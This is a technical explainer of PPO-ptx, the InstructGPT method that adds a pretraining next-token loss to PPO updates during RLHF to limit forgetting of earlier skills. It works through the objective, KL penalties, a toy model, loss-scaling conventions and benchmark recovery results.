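# Mixing pretraining or supervised loss into PPO updates for language models

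## How language models are trained from human feedback, and what that training can damage

PPO-ptx is a method for training a language model on human preferences while protecting the skills it already has. It combines proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with next-word training on the kind of text the model first learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) introduced it along with InstructGPT, a set of models built from GPT-3 to follow written instructions.

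### Next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Such products soon become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

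Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the sum is the log-likelihood of the text $x$. If a model gives the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the text has probability 0.05 and a log-likelihood of about −3.0 (with natural logarithms, as everywhere below). Training changes the weights to raise the log-likelihood, which is the same as lowering its negative, the next-token loss.

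Pretraining applies this loss to a huge and varied body of text, which for GPT-3 came mostly from the internet. The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a large pretrained model the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web pages. Still, pretraining gives the model a wide range of skills, including translation and reading comprehension, that a suitable prompt can bring out.

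### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. The 2022 recipe had three stages. According to Lambert, leading developers now run many more rounds but still use the same parts.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these demonstrations. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. It can teach a model to imitate an answer, but a demonstration doesn't show which of two other answers is better, or what to avoid.

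Comparisons carry that information, and the second stage uses them to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

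The gap between the two scores thus represents the log-odds that a labeler will choose the first answer. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant that made the average score of the labelers' own demonstrations zero.

The reward model only approximates human judgment. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the comparisons used to train it are noisy. Most of the ranked answers also came from the supervised models, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores an answer quite unlike those.

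### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each episode consists of one prompt, one sampled answer and its reward. Lambert notes that this differs greatly from the usual reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent acts many times and each action changes its surroundings. Here the whole answer counts as one action and does not affect the next prompt.

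Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and video games. When PPO is applied to a language model, the model samples answers to a batch of prompts, and a reward model scores each one. A second network, the value function, estimates at every token the reward that the finished answer will receive. The advantage is the actual reward minus the expected reward, somewhat smoothed in practice. If the value function predicts 0.4, an answer that scores 0.9 has an advantage of +0.5, and the update makes its tokens more probable. An answer that scores 0.1 has an advantage of −0.3, and the update makes its tokens less probable. Without this comparison, the update would reinforce mediocre answers along with good ones on a prompt where nearly any answer scores well.

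Sampling answers from a large model is expensive, so it pays to take several gradient steps on one batch. Schulman and colleagues warn that doing this naively often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy starts from the ratio between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability under the weights that generated the batch:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

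In a language model $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is everything before it, while $\pi$ (for "policy") denotes the model seen as a rule for choosing tokens. With $A_t$ for the advantage, PPO maximizes the average over all sampled tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the band from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest edge of the band, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If a token has an advantage of +2 and its ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped product is 2.6 and the clipped one is 2.4. The objective uses the smaller value, 2.4, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so making the token more likely no longer improves the objective. If the advantage is −2 at the same ratio, a bad token has become more likely. The products are then −2.6 and −2.4, the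 objective uses the unclipped −2.6, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore stops the update from pushing a ratio further in the rewarded direction once it has left the band, but still allows the update to correct a change in the wrong direction.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI sampled 512 answers per batch, split them into eight groups of 64 and took one step on each group. The run used 256,000 episodes drawn from about 31,000 distinct prompts, or 500 batches and about eight answers per prompt. Clipping compares the model only with itself at the start of the current batch. That comparison point is updated with every batch, so small changes in a consistent direction can add up to a large change over 500 batches.

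### KL divergence and the penalty on the reward

To limit the total drift, RLHF needs a fixed point of comparison and a measure of distance from it. The fixed point is a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one SFT produced, known as the reference model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

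It equals zero when the two distributions match, and it generally changes when $P$ and $Q$ trade places. Imagine a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training that favors A, the trained model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. With the trained model in first place the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. With the reference model in first place it is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. The gap widens as B disappears:

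| Trained model's probabilities for A and B | Reverse KL: KL(trained ‖ reference) | Forward KL: KL(reference ‖ trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |

In this example, reverse KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while forward KL grows without limit as the probability of B approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over answers from the trained model, which has almost stopped giving B, so B's disappearance has little effect on it. Forward KL averages over answers from the reference model, half of which are B. However, reverse KL imposes a large penalty when the trained model favors something the reference model would almost never have written.

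As Lambert derives, the next-token loss on a fixed body of text equals the forward KL from the distribution of that text to the model's distribution, plus a constant that training cannot change. The loss therefore rises sharply if the model stops giving probability to some kind of text in that body.

RLHF ordinarily uses the reverse direction, as a deduction from the reward:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

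The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which spreads the penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer. OpenAI used a $\beta$ of 0.02 for InstructGPT. At that value, a token with probability 0.6 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference model lowers the reward by 0.02 × log 3, or about 0.022. A token that is less probable under the trained model than under the reference model raises the reward slightly, but averaged over the trained model's own answers, the total penalty equals $\beta$ times the reverse KL, which is never negative.

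*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, gives several reasons for the penalty. The penalty rewards variety in the answers and keeps the model within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the paper's experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. The researchers relied on it for this because the labelers judged only style.

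The penalty measures drift only on answers to the training prompts. OpenAI's prompts came from its customers. By the labelers' count, about 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only 2.6% were for answering questions about a supplied passage. More than 96% of the data was in English. A model could stay close to its reference on prompts like these but change considerably on a French sentence or a reading-comprehension exercise, and the penalty would barely increase.

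### Forgetting, replay and the alignment tax

Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill while a model is trained on something new. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many skills. An update that improves answers to customers' prompts can alter weights that translation also depends on, and if the training data contains no translation, training produces no error signal to reverse the change. The standard countermeasure is replay, which mixes some of the old training data into the new so that damage to the old skill raises the loss and the next update can repair it. PPO-ptx adds replay to PPO, using pretraining text as the old data.

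The alignment tax is a broader notion than forgetting. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe it as a general worry that aligned models, meaning helpful, honest and harmless ones, may turn out weaker than raw ones. They looked for the tax in a very mild intervention, a long prompt of example conversations, where it is easy to measure by running the same test with and without the prompt. For a method that changes the weights, the tax is the drop in performance on other tasks between the original model and the aligned one. This drop may come from forgetting, or from a change in how the model answers while the skill itself remains intact.

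Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax because developers and customers have a reason to run the unaligned version of a model if alignment makes it worse at useful work. "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," they write, and their concern extends to future systems far more capable than GPT-3. This argument assumes that people want the tasks on which performance drops. But they also found that public test sets resemble their customers' requests rather poorly. Classification and question answering, which are common in such sets, accounted for only about 18% of what customers asked for. The case for removing the tax therefore rested less on the needs of OpenAI's customers in 2022 than on setting a precedent that a method meant for much stronger systems should not give people a standing reason to skip it.

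### The tests

Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with GPT-3 on a range of public datasets. Five of them matter most for the tax:

| Test | Task | Size | Measure | Solved examples in the few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a paragraph, or reply that the answer is not there | 11,873 examples | F1 | 4 further paragraphs with questions |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting, comparing or calculating from a passage | 9,536 examples | F1 | 4 further passages with questions |
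| QuAC | Answer a series of linked questions about a paragraph, as in a conversation | 7,306 examples | F1 | 2 further paragraphs with questions |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible continuation of a short description | 10,042 questions | Accuracy | 15 |
| WMT 2015 French to English | Translate a sentence | 1,500 pairs | BLEU | 15 |

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, and BLEU measures the overlap in short word sequences between a translation and a reference translation.

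The last column concerns the form of the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt also puts solved examples before the question, which show the model the task and the kind of answer the test requires. Neither prompt changes the model's weights. A model that does badly zero-shot but well few-shot probably still has the skill and was answering in the wrong form.

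The wording of an answer can greatly affect these scores. One DROP question asks which age group in a city was the second largest, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model trained to please human readers might reply, "The second most people were aged 25 to 44." This reply is correct and perhaps more helpful, but only three of its nine words match the expected answer, so its F1 by plain word overlap is 0.5, while the bare phrase would score 1. HellaSwag is less affected because it compares the probabilities the model gives to supplied continuations instead of scoring text the model writes.

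## How the mixed update works

PPO-ptx adds a term to PPO that measures how well the model still predicts pretraining text. Every update combines this term's gradient with PPO's, so the term can help correct worse predictions even when they barely raise the KL penalty.

### The objective

Ouyang and colleagues write the quantity that training maximizes in a single line. Let $x$ be a customer's prompt, $y$ the model's sampled answer and $z$ a piece of pretraining text. (The paper uses $x$ for both prompts and pretraining text.) Then

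$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first average runs over prompts and the model's own answers to them. Inside it are the reward model's score and, subtracted from it, the KL penalty, with the log of the ratio written as a difference of two logs. The second average runs over pretraining text.

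The symbol $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ refers to the model OpenAI trained as the starting point for reinforcement learning, not the SFT baseline in the paper's comparisons. OpenAI trained the baseline for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations, but trained the starting model for only two and mixed 10% pretraining data into the demonstrations. The main RL runs started from this second model and used it as the reference for the KL penalty. Even the PPO runs without the pretraining term therefore started from a model that had already had a little replay.

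The last term is ordinary next-token training. It needs only text, which OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data, and doesn't use prompts, sampled answers or a reward model. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 after trying a range of values. With $\gamma=0$, the objective is plain PPO. Researchers had already added supervised losses to reinforcement learning objectives before 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues did so with pretraining text to undo an alignment tax.

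The equation states the goal but leaves out PPO's clipping. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives a version closer to what a program computes, which replaces the first average with the clipped PPO objective and keeps the log-likelihood term unchanged. That term's coefficient is called $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$ in the paper because $\gamma$ already has another meaning there. The pretraining term doesn't train the value function, which has its own loss.

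The two parts act on the weights in much the same way. At the first step on a new batch every ratio $\rho_t$ equals 1, and the gradients from one sampled token and from one token of pretraining text are

$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Apart from how each loss is averaged, a pretraining token works like a sampled token with a constant advantage of $\gamma$. The pretraining term always pushes up the probability of the token that comes next in the text, whereas a sampled token's advantage can be negative. Raising one token's probability lowers the others', which limits these pushes. If "Paris" follows some phrase in 70% of the texts and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the upward pushes from those texts cancel the downward pushes from the other 30%. GPT-3 had already trained on this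 text, so the term should have little effect on average at the start of a run, but its effect grows as the model drifts.

### Two divergences in opposite directions

The next-token loss on a body of text equals a forward KL divergence plus a constant, so the objective can also take this form:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(D_{\text{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)+\text{constant}$$

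The first divergence is a reverse KL on answers to the training prompts, and the second is a forward KL on pretraining text. Only the second increases clearly if the model loses its ability to model French.

As a rough example, suppose that 1% of the pretraining tokens are French and that training on English prompts cuts the model's probability for the correct French token from 0.2 to 0.02. The loss on each of those tokens rises by log 10, or 2.3, so the average loss over all tokens rises by 0.023. If the program averages over tokens, a coefficient of 27.8 turns this into a drop of 0.64 in the objective. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.64 between two answers means that a labeler would prefer the better one about 65% of the time, so losing French lowers the objective as much as a clear drop in answer quality would. The pretraining term protects rare skills less, because its effect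 is proportional to how often a skill appears in the text. The same change in a skill that appears in only 0.01% of the tokens would lower the objective by 0.0064, which a small gain in reward could easily outweigh.

The pretraining term also differs from the KL penalty in that it pulls the model toward the text itself, through the forward KL, rather than toward an earlier model and its faults. It would therefore keep improving the model's predictions wherever GPT-3 had predicted badly.

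Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows that the reward and the penalty together amount to a single reverse KL divergence. Its target is the reference model's distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Without the pretraining term, maximizing the objective moves the model toward this target on the training prompts, but the target does not cover other text. PPO-ptx adds the pretraining data as a second target, and the two are compatible if the model can distinguish from the context which one applies.

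The pretraining term and the reward sometimes favor different outputs for similar contexts. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, the largest GPT-3 model wrote three more writing assignments. That is a reasonable continuation of a web page of school exercises, and the pretraining term favors such continuations on web pages. It is useless to a customer who asked for a story, which is the output the reward favors.

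### One update, step by step

Ouyang and colleagues computed the two gradients one after the other and added them together before changing the weights. A round of training went as follows:

1. The current model answers 512 prompts and the reward model scores the answers. The program works out the KL penalties and advantages, then splits the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64.
2. For the first minibatch, the program computes the clipped PPO loss and its gradient. It stores the gradient in a buffer, which holds one number for every weight in the model.
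3. It takes 512 pretraining examples, eight for each episode in the minibatch, and computes the next-token loss and its gradient. It multiplies this gradient by 27.8 and adds it to the buffer.
4. The optimizer makes one change to the weights, based on the sum in the buffer. The program then empties the buffer.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for the other seven minibatches, with more pretraining text each time. After that the model answers a new batch of prompts.

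The number 512 occurs twice here by coincidence, once for the episodes in a batch and once for the pretraining examples in a single update. Over the whole run the totals were:

| | One update | One batch of prompts | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 1 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Episodes | 64 | 512 | 256,000 |
| Pretraining examples | 512 | 4,096 | 2,048,000 |

The imbalance was probably even larger in tokens. OpenAI limited answers to about 1,000 tokens and used a context of about 2,000 tokens. If each pretraining example filled the context, the run processed about 4 billion tokens of pretraining text and at most about 250 million tokens of answers.

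Steps 2 and 3 use gradient accumulation. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the result is the same as if the program had computed both losses at once. This method saves memory because the program only has to keep the intermediate values of one pass at a time.

The mixed update adds the two gradients for each weight, after multiplying the pretraining gradient by 27.8. Suppose the PPO gradient for some weight is 1.0, in the direction that raises reward. If the pretraining gradient is zero, the sum is 1.0 and the PPO gradient alone determines the update. If the pretraining gradient is −0.02, the sum is 1.0 − 27.8 × 0.02, or 0.44, and the weight still moves toward higher reward. At −0.05, the sum is −0.39 and the weight moves the other way. The combined update thus favors changes that raise reward and do little harm to the prediction of ordinary text.

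The optimizer receives only the sum of the two gradients, which matters because OpenAI used Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the usual size of that weight's gradients. A factor common to both gradients therefore largely cancels, but their relative size, which $\gamma$ controls, still affects the step. If the program had taken separate steps with a separate Adam optimizer for each loss, the $\gamma$ factor of 27.8 would mostly have cancelled too, and $\gamma$ would hardly have mattered.

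PPO's clipping applies only to the sampled answers. Once a token's probability ratio has left the clipping range in the direction its advantage favors, that token stops contributing to the PPO gradient, but the pretraining gradient continues to change the weights. From the second minibatch on, the ratios reflect both the PPO and pretraining parts of earlier updates. The pretraining part can push an answer token's ratio out of the clipping range because the same weights determine the probabilities of the answers and the pretraining text.

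### A toy example

A model with two parameters can show why a stronger KL penalty can't replace the pretraining term. The model outputs "yes" or "no" in two contexts, a training prompt A and some other text B. Its log-odds of "yes", or logit, are $s+a$ in A and $s$ in B, where $s$ stands for weights that both contexts share and $a$ for weights that matter only in A. Both parameters start at 0, so "yes" and "no" are equally likely in both contexts. In A, "yes" gets a reward of 1 and "no" gets 0. In B, the pretraining data contain "yes" half the time, so the model's initial probabilities match the data.

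Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the probabilities of "yes". The reference model is the model at the start. The gradients are then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}=p_A(1-p_A)\,\big[1-\beta(s+a)\big],\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial a}+\gamma\,(0.5-p_B)$$

Without the pretraining term, the two gradients are identical, so $s$ and $a$ rise together until the bracket reaches zero. With $\beta=0.5$, this happens at $s+a=1/\beta=2$, so each ends at 1. The probability of "yes" in A rises to $e^2/(e^2+1)\approx 0.88$, which matches Lambert's formula for the tilted reference. The probability of "yes" in B also rises, to 0.73, even though "yes" earns no reward there.

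Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 stops the rise much earlier, at $s+a=0.4$. B stays close to its starting point, at 0.55, but A reaches only 0.60. The penalty protects B solely by preventing the model from learning A, because the penalty depends only on the sum $s+a$. The solution $(s,a)=(1,1)$ damages B and $(s,a)=(0,2)$ leaves it intact, but both have the same reward and penalty. Gradient ascent reaches the first because it moves $s$ and $a$ equally.

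The pretraining term distinguishes between these two solutions. With any positive $\gamma$, both gradients are zero only at $s=0$ and $a=2$. At that point, A stays at 0.88 and B returns to 0.50.

| Setting | $s$ | $a$ | "Yes" in A | "Yes" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0$ | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
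| $\beta=0.5$, any $\gamma>0$ | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Let $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and the step size be 1. On the first step $p_B$ is exactly 0.5, so the pretraining term has no effect, and $a$ and $s$ both rise by 0.25. On the second step $p_B$ is 0.56, and the pretraining term lowers $s$ by 0.06. The reward raises each number by 0.18, so $a$ gains 0.18 but $s$ gains only 0.11. The gap keeps widening, and eventually $s$ falls back to zero while $a$ rises to make up for it.

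In this example, the size of $\gamma$ affects only how long training takes, not where it ends. With a very small $\gamma$, the model first almost reaches $s=a=1$, then moves slowly toward the better solution. Dividing a small $\gamma$ by ten makes that second phase take roughly ten times as long. A real run stops after a set number of updates, so a coefficient that is too small can fail even where no conflict exists.

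The good result depends on $a$. Without $a$, one shared logit governs both contexts, so the model can no longer treat A and B differently. With $\beta=0.5$ and no pretraining term, both go to 0.88. With $\gamma=1$, both settle near 0.65, which leaves B partly damaged and gives up about a quarter of the reward in A. The tradeoff now depends on $\gamma$, with both at 0.82 when $\gamma=0.1$ and at 0.52 when $\gamma=10$.

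A large network lies somewhere between the two versions. It has far more weights than it needs to tell a customer's request from a French sentence, which brings it closer to the first version, but an update to weights shared by many skills rarely affects only one of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the validation reward falls as $\gamma$ rises. The drop could come from a conflict between the two goals or from slower progress on the reward within a fixed number of updates, and both can happen in the toy model.

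### Why coefficients from different papers do not compare

Values of $\gamma$ from different papers can't be compared directly, because the strength of the term also depends on the scale of the reward and on how the program adds up the losses. A $\gamma$ of 27.8 in one paper doesn't necessarily protect old skills 28 times as strongly as a $\gamma$ of 1 in another.

In the toy model with a shared logit, multiplying the reward by 10 preserves the balance only if $\beta$ and $\gamma$ also grow tenfold. With a reward of 10, a $\beta$ of 5 and a $\gamma$ still at 1, the outcome is 0.82, the same as with a $\gamma$ of 0.1 at the original reward scale. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores by a constant, which left their spread unchanged. Zheng and colleagues instead subtract a running mean from the rewards, divide by their standard deviation and clip extreme values. If the raw scores have a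 standard deviation of 2, this division halves the reward term, and $\gamma$ would also have to be halved to keep the same balance. In some of their experiments, they clipped rewards to between -0.3 and 0.3 before the KL penalty. A coefficient tuned to such rewards can't be reused directly with OpenAI's.

Some programs also normalize the advantages, or normalize only the advantages. Dividing each minibatch's advantages by their standard deviation keeps the PPO gradient at roughly the same strength throughout a run. Without this step, the advantages tend to shrink as the value function's predictions improve and the answers become more alike, so the pretraining term gains relative weight even though $\gamma$ hasn't changed.

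How the program adds up token losses can matter even more. Written out in full, $\log\pi_\theta(z)$ is a sum over all the tokens of a text, but many programs average over tokens. Suppose that the 64 answers in a minibatch have 100 tokens each and the 512 pretraining examples 2,000 each. With $\gamma=27.8$, the weight of a single pretraining token depends on the convention:

| How the program combines the token losses | Weight of one pretraining token, relative to an answer token with an advantage of 1 | If the pretraining data ratio doubles |
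|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens, in both losses | 0.17 | Total strength unchanged |
| Sum within each sequence, then average over sequences, in both losses | 3.5 | Total strength unchanged |
| Sum over all tokens, in both losses | 27.8 | Total strength doubles |
| Average over tokens for PPO, sum within each text for pretraining | About 350 | Total strength unchanged |

The same coefficient covers a range of about 2,000 to 1. The last column shows why any comparison should include the pretraining data ratio. More pretraining data makes the gradient less noisy, and it also makes the pretraining term stronger if the program sums over examples instead of averaging.

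Implementations often differ in how they average token losses. Lambert compares three ways of combining token losses in reinforcement learning, using a four-token answer and a seven-token answer with the same advantage. Averaging within each answer first gives each token of the short answer a gradient of 0.25 and each token of the long one 0.14. Averaging over all tokens at once, or dividing each answer's sum by the same fixed length, gives every token equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to problems in reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code that sets the order of averaging. One run drifts toward concise answers and the other toward rambling ones.

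Supervised training varies just as much in how token losses are combined. According to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning datasets, the training framework Open-Instruct sums them by default, while averaging is more common elsewhere. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, explains one reason to prefer the sum. With averaging, gradient accumulation can change what the model learns, though it is meant only to save memory. If a text of 10 tokens and another of 90 are averaged together, every token has a weight of 1/100. If the program processes the texts one at a time, averages each and then averages the results, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short text and 1/180 in the long one. The Tulu team switched to a summed loss and readjusted the learning rate.

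A programmer who changes how the pretraining loss is added up in a mixed update has to change $\gamma$ to match. Changing the learning rate would be enough if there were only one loss, but here it scales both gradients equally and can't restore the balance between them.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds with the same kind of mixed objective, using supervised examples because the researchers had no access to the original pretraining data. (The printed formula lacks the logarithm, evidently by mistake, since they describe the loss as the one from pretraining.) They used a $\gamma$ of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, with $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout. These coefficients alone don't show whether the constraint loosened, because other parts of the training changed too. From the second round on, the researchers trained their reward model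 with a penalty on large scores. Such a penalty tends to shrink the scores, and with smaller rewards a smaller $\gamma$ can constrain the model just as strongly. Each round also started from a different model and compared the answers with a different reference.

*Safe RLHF* trains on a cost for harmful answers as well as a reward for helpful ones, and weights the cost by a multiplier that changes during the run. A rising multiplier would otherwise increase the reinforcement learning gradient and make the supervised one negligible by comparison. The update therefore divides only the reinforcement learning part by one plus the multiplier, so that $\gamma$ keeps roughly the same meaning throughout the run.

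The InstructGPT paper gives the coefficient $\gamma$ (27.8), the data ratio and the batch sizes, but not how the program normalized the loss over a sequence. Ouyang and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data at a constant $\gamma$ and describe the benefit as better gradient estimates, which fits averaging the loss over examples, not summing it. It is unclear whether they summed or averaged over the tokens within each example. For a text that fills the context, this choice changes the effective weight of the pretraining loss by a factor of about 2,000.

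## What InstructGPT recovered and what it gave back

Ouyang and colleagues compared four kinds of model, each at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, the SFT baseline, PPO without the pretraining term, and PPO-ptx. Every reinforcement learning run used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which makes it easier to compare large and small models. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx is slightly harder, because the two final models of a given size may differ in learning rate as well as in $\gamma$. The researchers tried several learning rates with and without the pretraining term and kept the checkpoints that human raters scored highest.

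### Scores with solved examples in the prompt

PPO alone did serious damage to the largest model. With solved examples in the prompt, its SQuADv2 score fell by nearly 18 points and its translation score by a third. The pretraining term brought most of this back:

| 175B model, few-shot | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
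| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 117% |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |

A share above 100% means that PPO-ptx scored above GPT-3. The researchers watched SQuADv2 and DROP while they chose $\gamma$, so good scores on those two are partly due to that choice. QuAC, HellaSwag and translation are better evidence that the method works on skills nobody tuned it for.

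The smaller models show the same pattern. The next table gives the change from the GPT-3 model of the same size:

| Few-shot change from GPT-3 | 1.3B PPO | 1.3B PPO-ptx | 6B PPO | 6B PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.75 | −0.53 | −9.99 | +1.45 |
| DROP | −3.82 | −1.54 | −2.97 | −0.69 |
| QuAC | −4.21 | +3.38 | −1.15 | +0.64 |
| HellaSwag | −0.020 | +0.009 | −0.006 | +0.017 |
| French to English | −9.72 | −3.70 | −5.53 | −1.93 |

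PPO-ptx beat plain PPO on all five tests at all three model sizes, but its scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's at every size. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the costs of aligning models, describes the regressions as "mostly but not entirely mitigated", which fits these figures.

On all five tests, PPO hurt the 175B model more than either smaller model. After PPO, the 175B model scored below the 6B model on translation (26.58 against 29.96) and QuAC (36.00 against 40.63). Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported the opposite trend. Its small models lost performance on many tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved zero-shot and held steady few-shot. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how much performance a model loses, and results from OpenAI's recipe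 don't necessarily apply to another company's.

PPO didn't lower every score. In three smaller tests, a model labels snippets of film reviews as positive or negative (SST), judges whether a passage supports a conclusion (RTE), and works out which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). With solved examples, the 175B PPO model matched GPT-3 on SST at 0.944 and beat it on RTE by 0.711 to 0.614. PPO-ptx scored about the same on SST, at 0.938, and reached 0.765 on RTE. On WSC, GPT-3, PPO and PPO-ptx scored 0.798, 0.654 and 0.788. WSC has only 104 questions, so these scores represent 83, 68 and 82 right answers, and the apparent loss and recovery are differences of only 15 and 14 answers. PPO also improved summaries, raising their overlap with reference summaries from 0.196 to 0.227, and PPO-ptx kept most of that gain at 0.220.

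HellaSwag is the odd case because PPO-ptx scored well above GPT-3 instead of just returning to its level. With about 10,000 questions, the difference of 0.029 is too large to be sampling noise. HellaSwag measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is what the pretraining term trains. But GPT-3 had already trained on far more text from the same source, so it isn't obvious why a little more should help. The comparison doesn't include a run with the extra pretraining text and no PPO, which could show how much of the gain comes from the text itself.

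### Where recovery failed

The pretraining term helped much less when the prompt held no additional solved examples:

| Zero-shot F1 | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 1.3B | 17.68 | 13.29 | 14.70 | 14.71 |
| DROP, 6B | 19.96 | 13.23 | 12.34 | 10.64 |
| DROP, 175B | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| SQuADv2, 1.3B | 51.97 | 36.88 | 45.37 | 45.46 |
| SQuADv2, 6B | 58.66 | 46.53 | 47.42 | 47.23 |
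| SQuADv2, 175B | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |

On DROP, the 175B model lost more than half of its score under PPO, and the pretraining term restored only 15% of the lost points. At 6B, the score was lower with the term than without it. Zero-shot SQuADv2 recovered at 175B but not at the smaller sizes. Zero-shot translation partly recovered. The largest GPT-3 model scored 38.92, which fell to 24.16 after PPO but only to 34.28 with the term.

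The models seem to have kept more of the skill that DROP tests than these scores suggest. The 175B PPO-ptx model trails GPT-3 by 12 points zero-shot, but by only 2 with four solved passages in the prompt. The SFT baseline closes the gap entirely, going from nearly 12 points behind zero-shot to slightly ahead with the examples, at 35.85 against 35.27. Both models had learned to write helpful replies to customers, and the extra words in such replies can lower F1. Ouyang and colleagues also cut every answer at the first line break, so a model that opened with a remark and gave the number on the next line would get no credit for the number.

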